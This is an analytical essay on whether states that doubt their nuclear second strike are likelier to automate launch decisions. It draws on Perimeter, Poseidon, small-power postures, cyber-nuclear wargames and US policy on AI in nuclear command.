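The United States could probably build an unmanned nuclear bomber sooner than anyone else. Its new B-21 is reportedly "optionally manned", meaning it could fly with or without a crew. But a 2013 Air Force report on drones warned that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and might be ruled out even then. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said he wanted crews in the B-21 and liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

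These statements of preference are old and not binding. The later American promise to keep a human in the loop would not rule out unmanned nuclear platforms either, because a remote pilot could count as the human. The preference fits the insecurity argument, since a country with missile submarines at sea gains little from keeping its bombers airborne for a week. It also fits the simpler explanation that air forces prefer aircraft with pilots on board.

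On the public record, Russia has done little more than talk about an unmanned nuclear bomber. In 2012 a Russian air force general said the country could field one in the 2040s.

### Securing retaliation against adding accidents

The best argument that Poseidon is stabilising is that it would be poorly suited to starting a war. The torpedo takes a day and a half to arrive, which is too slow for a surprise attack on missile silos, and it cannot reach them anyway. In Schelling's terms, it does not threaten the American second strike but makes a first strike on Russia less rewarding. Like Perimeter, it might also make Russian leaders more willing to wait when a warning is ambiguous.

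How much more patient the torpedoes make leaders depends on what those leaders count as retaliation. Horowitz and colleagues think the gain would be marginal, because Poseidon threatens only coastal targets, not inland command centres, missile fields and cities. The earlier launch-on-warning example gives a rough idea of the effect. With a 50 per cent chance that it could still retaliate with its missiles, the insecure state launched once it thought an attack 67 per cent likely. Suppose its torpedoes would get through 80 per cent of the time if the missiles failed. If its leaders regard the destruction of New York and other ports as full retaliation, the threshold rises to 91 per cent. If they value it a quarter as much as a missile strike, the threshold rises to 71 per cent.

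Horowitz and colleagues may be too strict. They judge Poseidon by whether Russia could still hit the full range of targets it wants to threaten, but much less might deter an American president. They accept that being limited to coastal targets matters less when more of an enemy's important targets are on the coast. That would help the Haeil, if it works, because Busan and many Japanese cities and naval bases are by the sea.

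Putin also described Poseidon as a weapon against aircraft carriers, and a state confident that its torpedo can reach a fleet may be more willing to use a nuclear weapon at sea. Horowitz and colleagues think the threat could restrain NATO in a crisis, or lead it to promise to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A huge warhead is poorly suited to limited nuclear use against land targets, because the country attacked is unlikely to see the destruction of a port as limited.

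Unlike a Poseidon, an unmanned bomber could reach inland targets and return, but it would put nuclear weapons under remote control every day of the year. Suppose ten are always on patrol, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of an accident that leads to nuclear war. The combined risk is about 1 in 270 a year, nearly four times the risk that the secure state in the earlier example refused to accept. A Poseidon that stays aboard its submarine until a war adds little of this peacetime danger, while one left waiting on the seabed would add much more and could still hit only the coast.

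## How incentives differ between large and small nuclear powers

Russia, the state with the most warheads, is building Poseidon, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter. These examples count against the view that small nuclear powers will automate most. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that states which see themselves as highly vulnerable, such as North Korea "or even Pakistan", might be the most tempted to automate. Both are small in four ways: they have few warheads, an enemy might destroy much of their arsenal, their conventional forces are weaker than their main rivals', and their technology is limited. Other states are small in only one or two of these ways.

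### Four ways to be small

The number of warheads is the easiest of the four to measure but the least informative. The number of separate targets matters more, as the survival arithmetic showed. Large arsenals may need more automation than small ones because there is more to coordinate. In a few minutes, a few officers could assign targets to 50 missiles by hand, but not to 1,000. Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other after the Cold War, but Horowitz and colleagues cite reports that each could retarget its whole missile force in ten seconds. Russian missiles launched without a flight plan would reportedly return to their wartime targets automatically, so an accidental launch could hit the United States.

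Weak survivability gives a state a more direct reason to automate, since a machine could preserve its ability to retaliate after a first strike. But the same weakness can make the machine more dangerous. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) mentions rumours that North Korea once ran its nuclear command over its mobile phone network, which an enemy would probably jam as soon as a crisis began. Suppose North Korea connected a system like Perimeter to such a network. In the earlier Perimeter example, a false sensor report and a broken link to the leadership coincided once in 100,000 crises. If jamming makes the broken link almost certain, a false sensor report is enough by itself, and the risk rises to about 1 in 1,000.

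A state with weak conventional forces may need nuclear weapons it can use while its army is still fighting, so its leaders may have to give local commanders control of them early. A machine could in principle replace those commanders, but it would have to work on many mobile launchers near the front, amid jamming and thousands of conventional explosions. Engineers could hardly write rules in advance for every way a front might collapse.

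Limited technology mainly affects how safe an automated system would be. A state with ground radars but no infrared satellites cannot confirm a warning with a second kind of sensor, so it lacks the best protection against false alarms in the earlier launch-on-warning example. Testing is also expensive. Horowitz and colleagues note that NASA removed nearly all the errors from the space shuttle's software only by employing teams of engineers. That software had about 500,000 lines of code, while the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million.

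Data are also harder for a small state to get. A state with warning satellites can at least record other countries' missile tests and the harmless events that resemble them. A state without satellites has to borrow, buy or simulate such data. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the Texas National Security Review points out that systems trained on public data may reach different assessments from those trained on classified data. Leaders with little experience of AI can miss these problems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites research by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tend to trust it too much.

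These limits apply more to early warning than to automatic retaliation. A system that retaliates only after detecting nuclear explosions needs sensors on home soil and a way to send an order, but no satellites or machine learning. Soviet engineers tested much of such a system in 1984. The most drastic form of automation may therefore be the easiest for a technically weak state to build.

### What the weapons are for

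Narang's 2014 book *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* sorts the smaller nuclear powers by what they want their weapons to do. The political scientist Andrew Coe summarises the scheme in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015). A state with a *catalytic* posture uses its weapons to make a powerful patron, usually the United States, intervene on its behalf. A state with an *assured retaliation* posture threatens to strike back after a nuclear attack, and one with an *asymmetric escalation* posture threatens to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack.

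Narang expects a state with a reliable patron to choose the catalytic posture. Without a patron, a state that faces a stronger conventional enemy nearby should choose asymmetric escalation. Narang expects a state with neither a patron nor such an enemy to choose asymmetric escalation if its politicians trust the armed forces, and assured retaliation if they don't. Coe would drop the condition about trust, because a state that can win a conventional war gains little by threatening early nuclear use. This simpler rule correctly predicts Israel's posture after 1991 but not France's, while the reverse is true of Narang's theory.

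Automation would be almost useless to a state with a catalytic posture, because its patron has to notice the preparations and have time to act. South Africa had six weapons, which it later gave up. It kept them disassembled, and political, military and scientific representatives all had to take part in assembling one. Narang describes a plan to show the arsenal to Western officials if the country was losing a war, or else to test a single bomb. Even with so small an arsenal, the plan depended on people at every step.

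A state that relies on assured retaliation has more use for machines that keep orders flowing after an attack, but little reason to speed up the launch. Under asymmetric escalation, leaders have to decide in advance who can fire if the fighting cuts them off, and they might give that authority to a machine instead of an officer.

### Who can fire, and when

The political scientist Peter Feaver proposed a general framework for new nuclear states in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, an article from the early 1990s. He worked by deduction because reliable data were scarce. Feaver distinguished *assertive* control, in which political leaders keep tight control of the weapons themselves, from *delegative* control, in which officers in the field can use them. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Narang and Arceneaux (2021) argue that this distinction leaves out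 time. Somebody has to be physically able to fire the weapon, so every state hands over that ability at some point.

Narang thinks a state might delegate launch authority in peacetime for opposite reasons. It may be confident in its officers and safeguards, as Britain is, or too afraid of losing contact with its forces to wait. Pakistan may briefly have had this fear after its 1998 tests. Outsiders therefore can't infer that a state is insecure just because its forces could fire without fresh orders.

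Arceneaux's theory predicts that a state facing a conventionally stronger enemy nearby will delegate control of its nuclear weapons in peacetime if its government is safe at home. If the government also fears a coup or revolt, it will adopt what Arceneaux calls *conditional* control, keeping the weapons centralised in peacetime and handing them over early in a crisis. A government that fears only its domestic opponents will hand them over late in a crisis. If it fears neither, the outcome depends on how much independence the armed forces have. Arceneaux reports that the theory predicts nine of ten cases correctly, which is a good result, though ten cases are few for a theory with three variables.

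The theory isn't about automation, but it suggests which governments would want it most. A government that fears both invasion and its own officers wants its weapons launched if it is cut off, but doesn't want the officers to be able to launch them sooner. Conditional control is an imperfect solution because leaders have to hand over the weapons when events are most confusing. A machine that unlocked the weapons only after preset signs of attack would seem to avoid this problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related argument that autocrats might accept dangerous uses of AI because they often distrust their soldiers. An elected government with equally exposed missiles could more easily trust its generals with control of them.

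### Britain and France

Britain has about a twentieth as many warheads as Russia and only submarines to carry them. According to Narang, each submarine on patrol has everything its crew needs to launch, even if the crew loses contact with London. The letters of last resort tell the commander what to do if the government is dead. Because Britain already relies on a hidden submarine and trusted officers to respond to a decapitation strike, automating the launch would add a risk of error for very little gain. Even with the same number of warheads, the calculation would change if an enemy learned to track the submarine, because Britain might then lose every warhead it had at sea in a single attack.

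During the Cold War, France had a small nuclear arsenal and weaker conventional forces than the Soviet Union. Besides its submarines, it deployed short-range nuclear weapons, and Arceneaux describes how it gave its First Army the ability to use them. The aim was to stop the Soviet Union from achieving even a limited victory on the ground. France responded to its conventional weakness by trusting commanders, and nothing in Arceneaux's account suggests that it wanted to automate their decisions.

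*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that Britain, France, China and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. Britain and France have little to gain by breaking this promise, because their submarines could retaliate even after a first strike.

### Israel and India

Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. During the 1973 war, it wanted American supplies to hold off Syrian and Egyptian forces. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan allegedly ordered a check of the nuclear forces, which Narang believes he meant the United States to notice. Henry Kissinger, then the US secretary of state, denied that the signal had forced him to act. People could start and stop such a signal as the war went on, which is hard to do with a preset trigger.

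After 1991 Israel moved to assured retaliation. Coe attributes this to the Gulf War, in which the United States smashed Iraq's military power and left Israel able to defeat its neighbours with conventional forces. Israel's very small size gives it some reason to worry about a first strike, and it has the technical skill to automate. But it is poor evidence for or against the idea that small nuclear powers automate, because it can hardly announce an automatic response from weapons it doesn't admit to owning, and its secrecy would also hide any such system it had built.

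India is a more useful test because it has to deter two nuclear-armed rivals with a small arsenal and a young submarine force. Arceneaux interviewed retired Indian commanders and officials and found unusually tight political control. The prime minister must separately approve arming the weapons, dispersing them, attaching them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. Until at least the mid-2000s, one civilian agency held the nuclear cores and another held the triggers and detonators, while the armed forces had only the missiles and aircraft.

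One reason for this is domestic. Admiral Arun Prakash, a retired naval officer, told Arceneaux that Indian politicians feared that access to nuclear weapons would give the armed forces power over them. India can also tolerate the delay, because mountains protect its border with China and its conventional forces are stronger than Pakistan's. If a first strike broke the chain of command, the weapons would probably stay unused, and Indian leaders seem to accept that risk. The main device for nuclear weapons that Arceneaux's sources discuss is an electronic lock, which makes a launch harder.

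India is therefore evidence against the idea that a small, exposed arsenal is enough to make a government automate retaliation. But its arrangements may be changing, because some newer missiles come in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached, and submarines have to carry complete weapons. Arceneaux's interviewees expect codes and rules to preserve political control, though some of them used to run the system and would naturally defend it. Narang thinks India might hand over the ability to launch earlier than it used to, so that it could strike Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons first.

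### Russia

The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, a huge army and a large corps of weapons engineers. It still worried that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, and a large arsenal does not solve that problem. It built Perimeter and also automated the transmission of battle orders. Since 2014 Russia has run a National Defence Control Centre in Moscow, which combines information for conventional and nuclear operations, according to Horowitz and colleagues.

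Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, groups Russia with North Korea as states that keep tight control in peacetime and give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. Arceneaux also writes that Russia stores its warheads apart from its ballistic missiles in peacetime. That may be true of short-range missiles, but it conflicts with Kristensen and Korda's account of Russian missiles on high alert. The comparison with North Korea is more convincing for Russia's battlefield nuclear weapons than for its intercontinental missiles.

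### When a strong state frightens a weak one

How much a state fears for its nuclear arsenal also depends on its rival. A strong state buys satellites, drones and precise missiles mostly to win conventional wars, but many of these systems could also find and destroy nuclear launchers. The roundtable's *Introduction* describes the further worry that an attacker using only conventional weapons might expect its victim to hesitate before replying with nuclear ones, even after losing much of its nuclear force. The weaker state may respond by adopting launch on warning or predelegating launch authority, which the stronger state never intended to provoke.

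Better tracking threatens a small arsenal far more than a large one, so equal progress by two rivals still leaves the one with the smaller arsenal at a disadvantage. A rivalry between two states can also threaten a third. India has reason to buy long-range missiles and better surveillance because of China, but Pakistan has to assume that India could use them against Pakistan.

A strong state can misjudge how its military purchases affect a weak rival's decision to automate. Suppose the weak state thinks automating would lower its chance of suffering a disarming attack by 0.0005 but add 0.001 to the chance of an equally bad accidental war. Under the earlier rule, it does not automate. The strong state then buys better sensors for conventional war, and the weak state now thinks automating would lower the chance of attack by 0.002. It automates, and both states face the extra 0.001 chance of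 accidental war. If the strong state assumed its rival felt as safe as it did, it would have left this risk out when it decided to buy the sensors.

Horowitz and colleagues warn that states see automation so differently that one may misjudge the risks another will take to protect its deterrent. James Woolsey's disbelief at hearing about Perimeter suggests that even a former CIA director could make this mistake. The weak state's fears may be rational. The historian Francis Gavin argues in the same roundtable that the United States has never truly accepted that its adversaries' nuclear weapons should deter it.

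### Threatening to automate

A weak state might try to gain the deterrent benefit of an automated system without building one. Narang's statistical study *What Does it Take to Deter?* gives it a reason to look for a frightening threat. The study found that small arsenals deter little, that even assured retaliation fails to prevent intense conventional conflict, and that only asymmetric escalation deters both the start of a conflict and its escalation. In a roundtable review of Narang's book, Coe criticises similar statistics because a dangerous neighbour affects both the posture a state chooses and how often it is attacked, and Narang's analysis does not separate the two.

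The case studies are stronger evidence. Pakistan switched from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998 while India's posture stayed the same, and Narang (2010) used this in *Posturing for Peace?* to isolate the effect of the switch. Coe finds it convincing that Pakistan's newer posture made India hesitate to use serious force on Pakistani territory. That posture did not stop India from striking Pakistani bases in May 2025.

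An automatic trigger might make such a threat more believable, and Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state facing a stronger conventional enemy could use uncertainty about the trigger to limit an attack. Whether the state should build one depends partly on its engineers' skill. Suppose a working machine would lower the chance of a disarming attack by 0.005, while announcing one without building it would lower the chance by 0.002, because the enemy would not fully believe the announcement. Assume, as before, that a disarming attack and an accidental war are equally bad.

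| State | Added chance of accidental war | Net gain from building the machine | Net gain from only announcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good engineering | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Poor engineering | 0.01 | −0.005 | 0.002 |

A state with poor engineering does better to bluff about automating launch than to do it, although a rival that knows this will be harder to convince. A rival that believes the announcement might also attack before it expects the system to be running. If an attack comes anyway, the state will have no automated system to send a launch order.

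A state can also create much of the same danger by letting officers decide when to launch, without automating the decision. Narang observes that once Pakistan had sent short-range weapons to the front and lost contact with them, it might have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery would have to judge whether the country's survival was at stake. An invader would have to worry about all ten. A state that trusts its officers therefore has less need for a doomsday machine, even as a threat.

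### Which kind of smallness matters

The table compares some of these states. Its judgments about survivability are rough, and they concern what leaders appear to have believed.

| State | Few warheads | Doubt about survival of weapons or command | Conventionally weaker than main rival | Limited technology | What happens if leaders are cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Low | Yes, but has allies | No | Submarine officers open a letter |
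| India | Yes | Moderate | Not against Pakistan; terrain helps against China | Partly | A designated successor decides; otherwise weapons probably stay unused |
| Soviet Union, 1980s | No | High, especially for command | No, in Europe | No | Perimeter passes on launch authority |
| North Korea | Yes | High | Yes | Yes | Probably a standing order to strike |

Of the four kinds of smallness, weak survivability, as leaders themselves see it, best explains why states automate. The Soviet Union had no shortage of warheads, soldiers or engineers, yet it went furthest towards automatic retaliation. Only weak survivability applied to it, mainly because its command system was vulnerable. Britain has few warheads, but it has much less doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike, and it relies on people to do so.

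A state's doubt about its second strike doesn't fully explain whether it will automate its nuclear forces. India has some reason for such doubt but would rather risk failing to retaliate than loosen political control. Conventional weakness helps explain why states differ, because a government that might lose its territory within days has less freedom to wait. Technology affects which kind of automated system an insecure state can build and how dangerous it will be. The number of warheads matters mostly when it leaves an attacker with few targets.

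If this is right, a change in survivability should affect a state's interest in automation more than a change in the size of its arsenal. North Korea could double its arsenal and still want an automatic response if its leader remained easy to kill. If Britain's submarines were no longer safe, it could become interested in automation for the first time, even with the same number of warheads.

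## Evidence on whether insecurity leads to automation

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) approximates the ideal test of the insecurity argument with a wargame, an exercise in which people play a country's leaders in a crisis. The ideal test, which nobody can run on real governments, would make some of a group of similar states doubt that they could retaliate and then compare which ones automated.

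### A wargame about hacked command systems

The game had 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories and Stanford University. Each team of four to six played the cabinet of "Our State", which faced "Other State", an equally strong nuclear power. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region, takes over the region and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades and mobilises its nuclear forces, and the players learn that Other State is considering using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from a list of 16 actions, and players then explained their choices in a survey.

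Teams differed only in what the organisers told them about nuclear command. Those with a *vulnerability* learned that Other State had a cyberattack that would probably stop them from launching nuclear weapons. Those with an *exploit* learned that they had such an attack themselves. The organisers randomly gave each team both, one or neither. They deliberately chose a worst case, since an attack this effective is unlikely unless the victim has a highly centralised command system with few backups.

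The vulnerable teams were slower than the others to alert or use their nuclear forces, contrary to the idea that vulnerability makes leaders rush to strike.

| Condition | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Nuclear alert, second crisis | Nuclear use, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | Almost 90% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | Almost 90% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Lowest of the four | 0% |
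| Neither | 28% | Higher than with vulnerability only | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 81 per cent of all teams put their forces on alert and 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

Schneider and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences in the text, but we can check them roughly by assuming that the four conditions had about equal numbers of teams. On that assumption, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all nine had an exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 500. The gap in alerts during the first crisis is much weaker evidence, because a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in five. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is about three teams, so it is little evidence of whether a vulnerability restrains a team that also has an exploit.

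The surveys suggest why vulnerable teams held back. Among players with only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second thought it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One player explained that the team "thought NC3 [nuclear command, control and communications] might be compromised".

The game's design may explain part of this restraint. The cyberattack would have blocked every launch, including a first strike, so a vulnerable team could not count on avoiding the problem by striking first. A state whose missiles might not survive an attack can still launch them before it comes. The game is therefore better evidence about states that doubt their command systems than about states with vulnerable silos or submarines.

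Teams with an exploit seem to have been overconfident. The organisers described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same uncertain terms, yet players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the enemy's. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of teams with both the exploit and the vulnerability. Slightly over 30 per cent of teams without an exploit still included such an attack in their plans.

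Many teams wanted the cyberattack to open the way for a larger attack. Forty-three described counterforce in their written plans for the second crisis. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces raids, and four planned only other attacks. This makes an insecure state's fear of being disarmed look more reasonable, since it suggests that a rival with such a weapon might use it.

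### What vulnerable teams wrote about automation

Schneider and colleagues report that "many teams" facing a vulnerability turned to predelegation or automation. This finding comes closest to the insecurity argument, but they support it with quotations from plans and surveys and do not say how often it happened in each condition. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another would disable its command network to bring it to "an autonomous level". A third would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

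The quoted plans to automate or predelegate all come from teams with a vulnerability, as expected if the argument is right. But the quotations were chosen to illustrate a finding, so they cannot show how common such plans were, or how many teams without a vulnerability had the same idea.

One team's plan for dealing with its vulnerability also created a new danger. The team, which had both an exploit and a vulnerability, told its lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system. A cyberattack that killed nobody could then have started a nuclear war. The team intended to tell Other State about the order, presumably to deter such an attack, but an intruder who was only looking around the network might have triggered the retaliation by mistake.

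Vulnerable teams had few alternatives to automation in the game. A real government that doubted its command system could take ten years to build submarines, spare radios and backup headquarters, but these teams had about three hours to play both crises. They could also automate just by writing a sentence, without paying for the machine, testing it or living with it in peacetime. The game therefore supports the claim that leaders in a crisis with a weak command system will find automation attractive, but it is much weaker evidence that they will build it beforehand.

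### How the shape of a network matters

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) uses network theory to examine when a cyberattack could have the effect assumed in the game. Breaking one or two hubs may be enough to stop a network in which everything passes through a few large ones, whereas an attacker would have to break a large share of a network with many small hubs and many routes between them. Governments still have reasons to build centralised networks, which are cheaper and faster and give leaders tighter control.

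On this account, the attack in the game is among the most dangerous possible and the least likely to succeed. Command centres are hard to reach because an intruder would need physical access to cables or a position from which to intercept encrypted signals. Schneider thinks the more likely danger is false data that makes officers distrust their systems, particularly if few of them understand the algorithms that process the data. More automation would not clearly reduce that distrust and might increase it.

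The article also discusses the risk of deliberate escalation by weaker states, and suggests that North Korea would need only "a small nudge" about the vulnerability of its command system to use nuclear weapons first. Vulnerable teams in the wargame showed restraint instead, but they faced an equal, had nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air, and did not fear being overthrown. The finding may therefore not apply to North Korea, one of the main states the insecurity argument is about.

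### Rivals with unknown algorithms

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, tested a related question in two crisis games in early 2023, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, played "Green State" in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, "Purple State", over one of Green's allies. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups, only one of which knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent over three rounds, ending with conventional strikes on Green's warning radars, satellites and air bases.

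Knowledge of the rival's AI made no statistically significant difference to how players handled the early crisis, which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But it did affect their response to the strikes in the final round. Players with this knowledge chose limited attacks on Purple's forces, while players without it chose a stronger conventional response, which they hoped would shock Purple into stopping.

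CSIS treats the lack of other differences as evidence against the view that AI makes crises more likely to escalate. A study with 29 players is too small to support that inference, because with about 15 in each group, even a gap of 30 percentage points could fail to reach statistical significance.

These games provide little direct evidence on whether insecurity leads to automation, because both states had a secure second strike and players had no reported option to automate. They do suggest an indirect route, in which a state that hides its AI may provoke heavier conventional attacks, which could then threaten its nuclear command system. Some players worried about this as attackers, fearing that cutting communications would leave the enemy's algorithms with old information and make their advice worse.

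### The United States as the secure case

The United States has a secure second strike, so if the insecurity argument is right, we would expect it to automate routine work freely but keep machines away from the decision to launch. Its public policy broadly fits this prediction.

Since December 2024, US law has included a statement that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that publishes US legal material. The safeguards it lists are the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Congress wrote the statement into law, and in that way it goes further than the promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. But it is a statement of policy, worded as "should not", and it does not list forbidden systems.

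The nuclear weapons provision in the US National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025 allows AI to support early warning and strategic communications as long as people make critical decisions, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Encode is a campaign group that helped develop the provision.

Agahi notes that American early warning is already semi-automated, and the government is modernising the whole command system. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is still working on AI to protect that system from cyberattack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that AI is entering nuclear systems before governments have the means to manage the risks, and calls on every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards.

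### Comparing the nine states

The table sets this secure case beside the other nuclear-armed states. The judgments about insecurity are rough and concern what leaders appear to believe.

| State | Insecurity | Known automation in warning, launch or delivery | Stated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Low | Semi-automated warning; automatic transmission after a person activates the order | Human in the loop; 2024 law on AI and nuclear safeguards |
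| Britain | Low | None known in the launch decision | Humans keep key nuclear decisions |
| France | Low | None known in the launch decision | Humans keep key nuclear decisions |
| China | High in recent years, perhaps falling | Fast warning sensors; research on software that merges their data | Humans decide on nuclear use; no first use |
| Russia | High about command and future missile defences | Perimeter, built by the Soviet Union; Poseidon, in development | Not among the four states that Horowitz lists as pledging human control |
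| India | Moderate | None known in the launch decision | Political leaders control nuclear use |
| Pakistan | High, especially about conventional war | None known in the launch decision | A committee under the prime minister decides |
| North Korea | High | Haeil underwater drone, tested; no confirmed launch machine | 2022 law promises an "automatic" strike if command is in danger |
| Israel | Unclear | Unknown | Does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons |

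None of the three secure states is known to have automated the launch decision or built an unmanned nuclear delivery platform. The clearest examples of risky automation come from the Soviet Union and Russia, and North Korea's drone is a more doubtful one. This is what we would expect if insecurity leads to automation. India, Pakistan and China also have reasons to doubt their security, but there is no public evidence that any of them has let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Insecurity may therefore make risky automation possible without making it likely.

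Nine nuclear-armed states are too few to establish even a correlation between insecurity and automation. Suppose we count Russia and North Korea as the two states with risky automation, and those two plus China, India and Pakistan as the five insecure states. If insecurity had nothing to do with automation, there would still be a 28 per cent chance that both automating states were among the five insecure ones. The cases also aren't independent, because Russia inherited its most important system from the Soviet Union.

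### Do autocrats automate because they distrust soldiers?

Russia and North Korea are also autocracies, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that autocrats may automate because they distrust their soldiers. This explanation predicts automation in much the same countries as the insecurity argument, because Russia, China and North Korea are autocracies with reasons to fear for their nuclear forces, while Britain, France and the United States are democracies with secure ones. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require evidence from an insecure democracy or a secure autocracy.

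The United States in the 1980s was close to being an insecure democracy, since American analysts shared the Soviet fear that a first strike would destroy command. The United States relied on predelegation while the Soviet Union built Perimeter, possibly because the two governments differed in how far they trusted their officers. Perimeter fits this explanation imperfectly because, by most accounts, it also left the final action to officers, though later and under stricter conditions.

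Leaders in democracies can also distrust their soldiers, as India's elected politicians do, but those politicians are not known to have replaced soldiers with a machine. In Pakistan the army dominates nuclear policy, so the country's leaders have less reason to use automation to control the army.

Autocracy can also work against automation. Horowitz accepts that a ruler who wants to centralise force might hesitate to hand power to a machine. Autocrats also often keep several rival armed forces so that none can seize power, which conflicts with putting one robotic force under a single headquarters. A ruler who automates still has to trust programmers and maintenance crews, who could sabotage the machines, perhaps with less chance of being noticed than a general who refused an order. Distrust of soldiers seems to explain which remedy a frightened government chooses better than it explains whether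 the government looks for one.

### Three stages of trust

A government might also automate because it is too impressed by a new technology, whether or not the government is insecure. Horowitz expects people to trust a technology too much at first (*automation bias*), then too little (the *trust gap*), and finally about the right amount (*calibration*).

Horowitz illustrates a trust gap with the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. The delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt their army. A more recent survey found that soldiers calling for air support preferred piloted aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.

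Leaders' trust in a machine can hide the effect of insecurity. In the earlier arithmetic, the machine added 0.001 to the chance of accidental war. It lowered the chance of a disarming attack by 0.0001 for a secure state and by 0.005 for an insecure one. The table shows what each state would do if its leaders misjudged the risk of accidents, assuming that a disarming attack and an accidental war are equally bad.

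| Stage | Chance of accidental war that leaders think the machine adds | Secure state | Insecure state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.00005 | Automates | Automates |
| Trust gap | 0.01 | Does not automate | Does not automate |
| Calibration | 0.001 | Does not automate | Automates |

In this example, secure and insecure states behave differently only when both governments judge the machine correctly. If everyone is overexcited or disillusioned, they behave alike. A comparison that found no difference could therefore reflect opinion about AI at the time, even if insecurity still mattered.

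Horowitz notes that many observers think AI is in a period of hype. If nuclear organisations shared that enthusiasm, even secure states would be likely to feel tempted to automate dangerously. The United States has been cautious, which suggests that these organisations are more sceptical than the wider public, or that they see so little to gain from automation that optimism about AI hardly matters.

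The model is hard to test because there is no independent way to tell which stage a military has reached. An observer can say that a state trusts AI too much if it automates and too little if it refuses. Horowitz calls the model "notional" and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, spread steadily without a burst of hype. Different parts of one government may also be at different stages, for example if its intelligence analysts rely on AI every day but its missile crews have never used it.

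### Replacing old equipment

States may automate simply because old equipment wears out and its replacement is digital. In 2017 the United States began a nuclear modernisation that, according to Schneider and colleagues, set aside more than $77 billion to replace older analogue command systems with modern computing and communications. The United States was a secure state, and fear of a disarming strike isn't needed to explain its decision.

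Routine modernisation also increases the need for automation. Modern sensors send far more data than the few warning satellites of the Cold War, so people need software to sort it. Schneider's 2026 article describes how this concentrates data in large processing centres, where machine learning can maintain warning even if some sensors fail. A government can come to depend on an algorithm through a series of purchases, without ever deciding to give machines a larger role in nuclear decisions.

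If routine replacement drives automation, the richest and most technically advanced states should automate the most. The United States fits this prediction well in message handling and warning data. Routine replacement explains Perimeter and Poseidon poorly, because neither was simply a newer version of an older system.

Defenders of the insecurity argument can reply that it concerns only *risky* automation. That is reasonable, but it can make the argument impossible to refute if analysts judge risk by who owns the system. They often treat China's research on merging sensor data as a sign that it fears a surprise attack, but see the same work in the United States as ordinary modernisation. A fair test needs a definition of risk that is the same for every state. It could count a system as risky if it removes the last person able to stop a launch, puts a nuclear weapon on patrol without a crew,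 or removes an independent check on a warning.

### What outsiders can't see

The public record may miss the systems that matter most. Perimeter had been in service for about eight years before Blair published his detailed account of it. A state could have built a similar system in 2020 that outsiders still don't know about. The missing cases might support the argument if insecure states are hiding automated systems, or weaken it if secure states have built some too.

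States also differ in what they reveal. American laws and budgets are public, so outsiders hear about even fairly minor uses of AI. North Korea advertises weapons that may not work as described, and Israel says almost nothing. A table of *known* automation therefore partly reflects how open or boastful each state is. Horowitz accepts that there is too little evidence for an empirical judgment, and presents the link between automation and second-strike confidence as something to test in the coming years.

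Wargames avoid the secrecy problem but replace leaders with volunteers. In the cyber-nuclear game, 71 per cent of players were American and only 16 per cent reported nuclear expertise. Experience in government might change the results, since members of parliament and the public reacted differently in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments.

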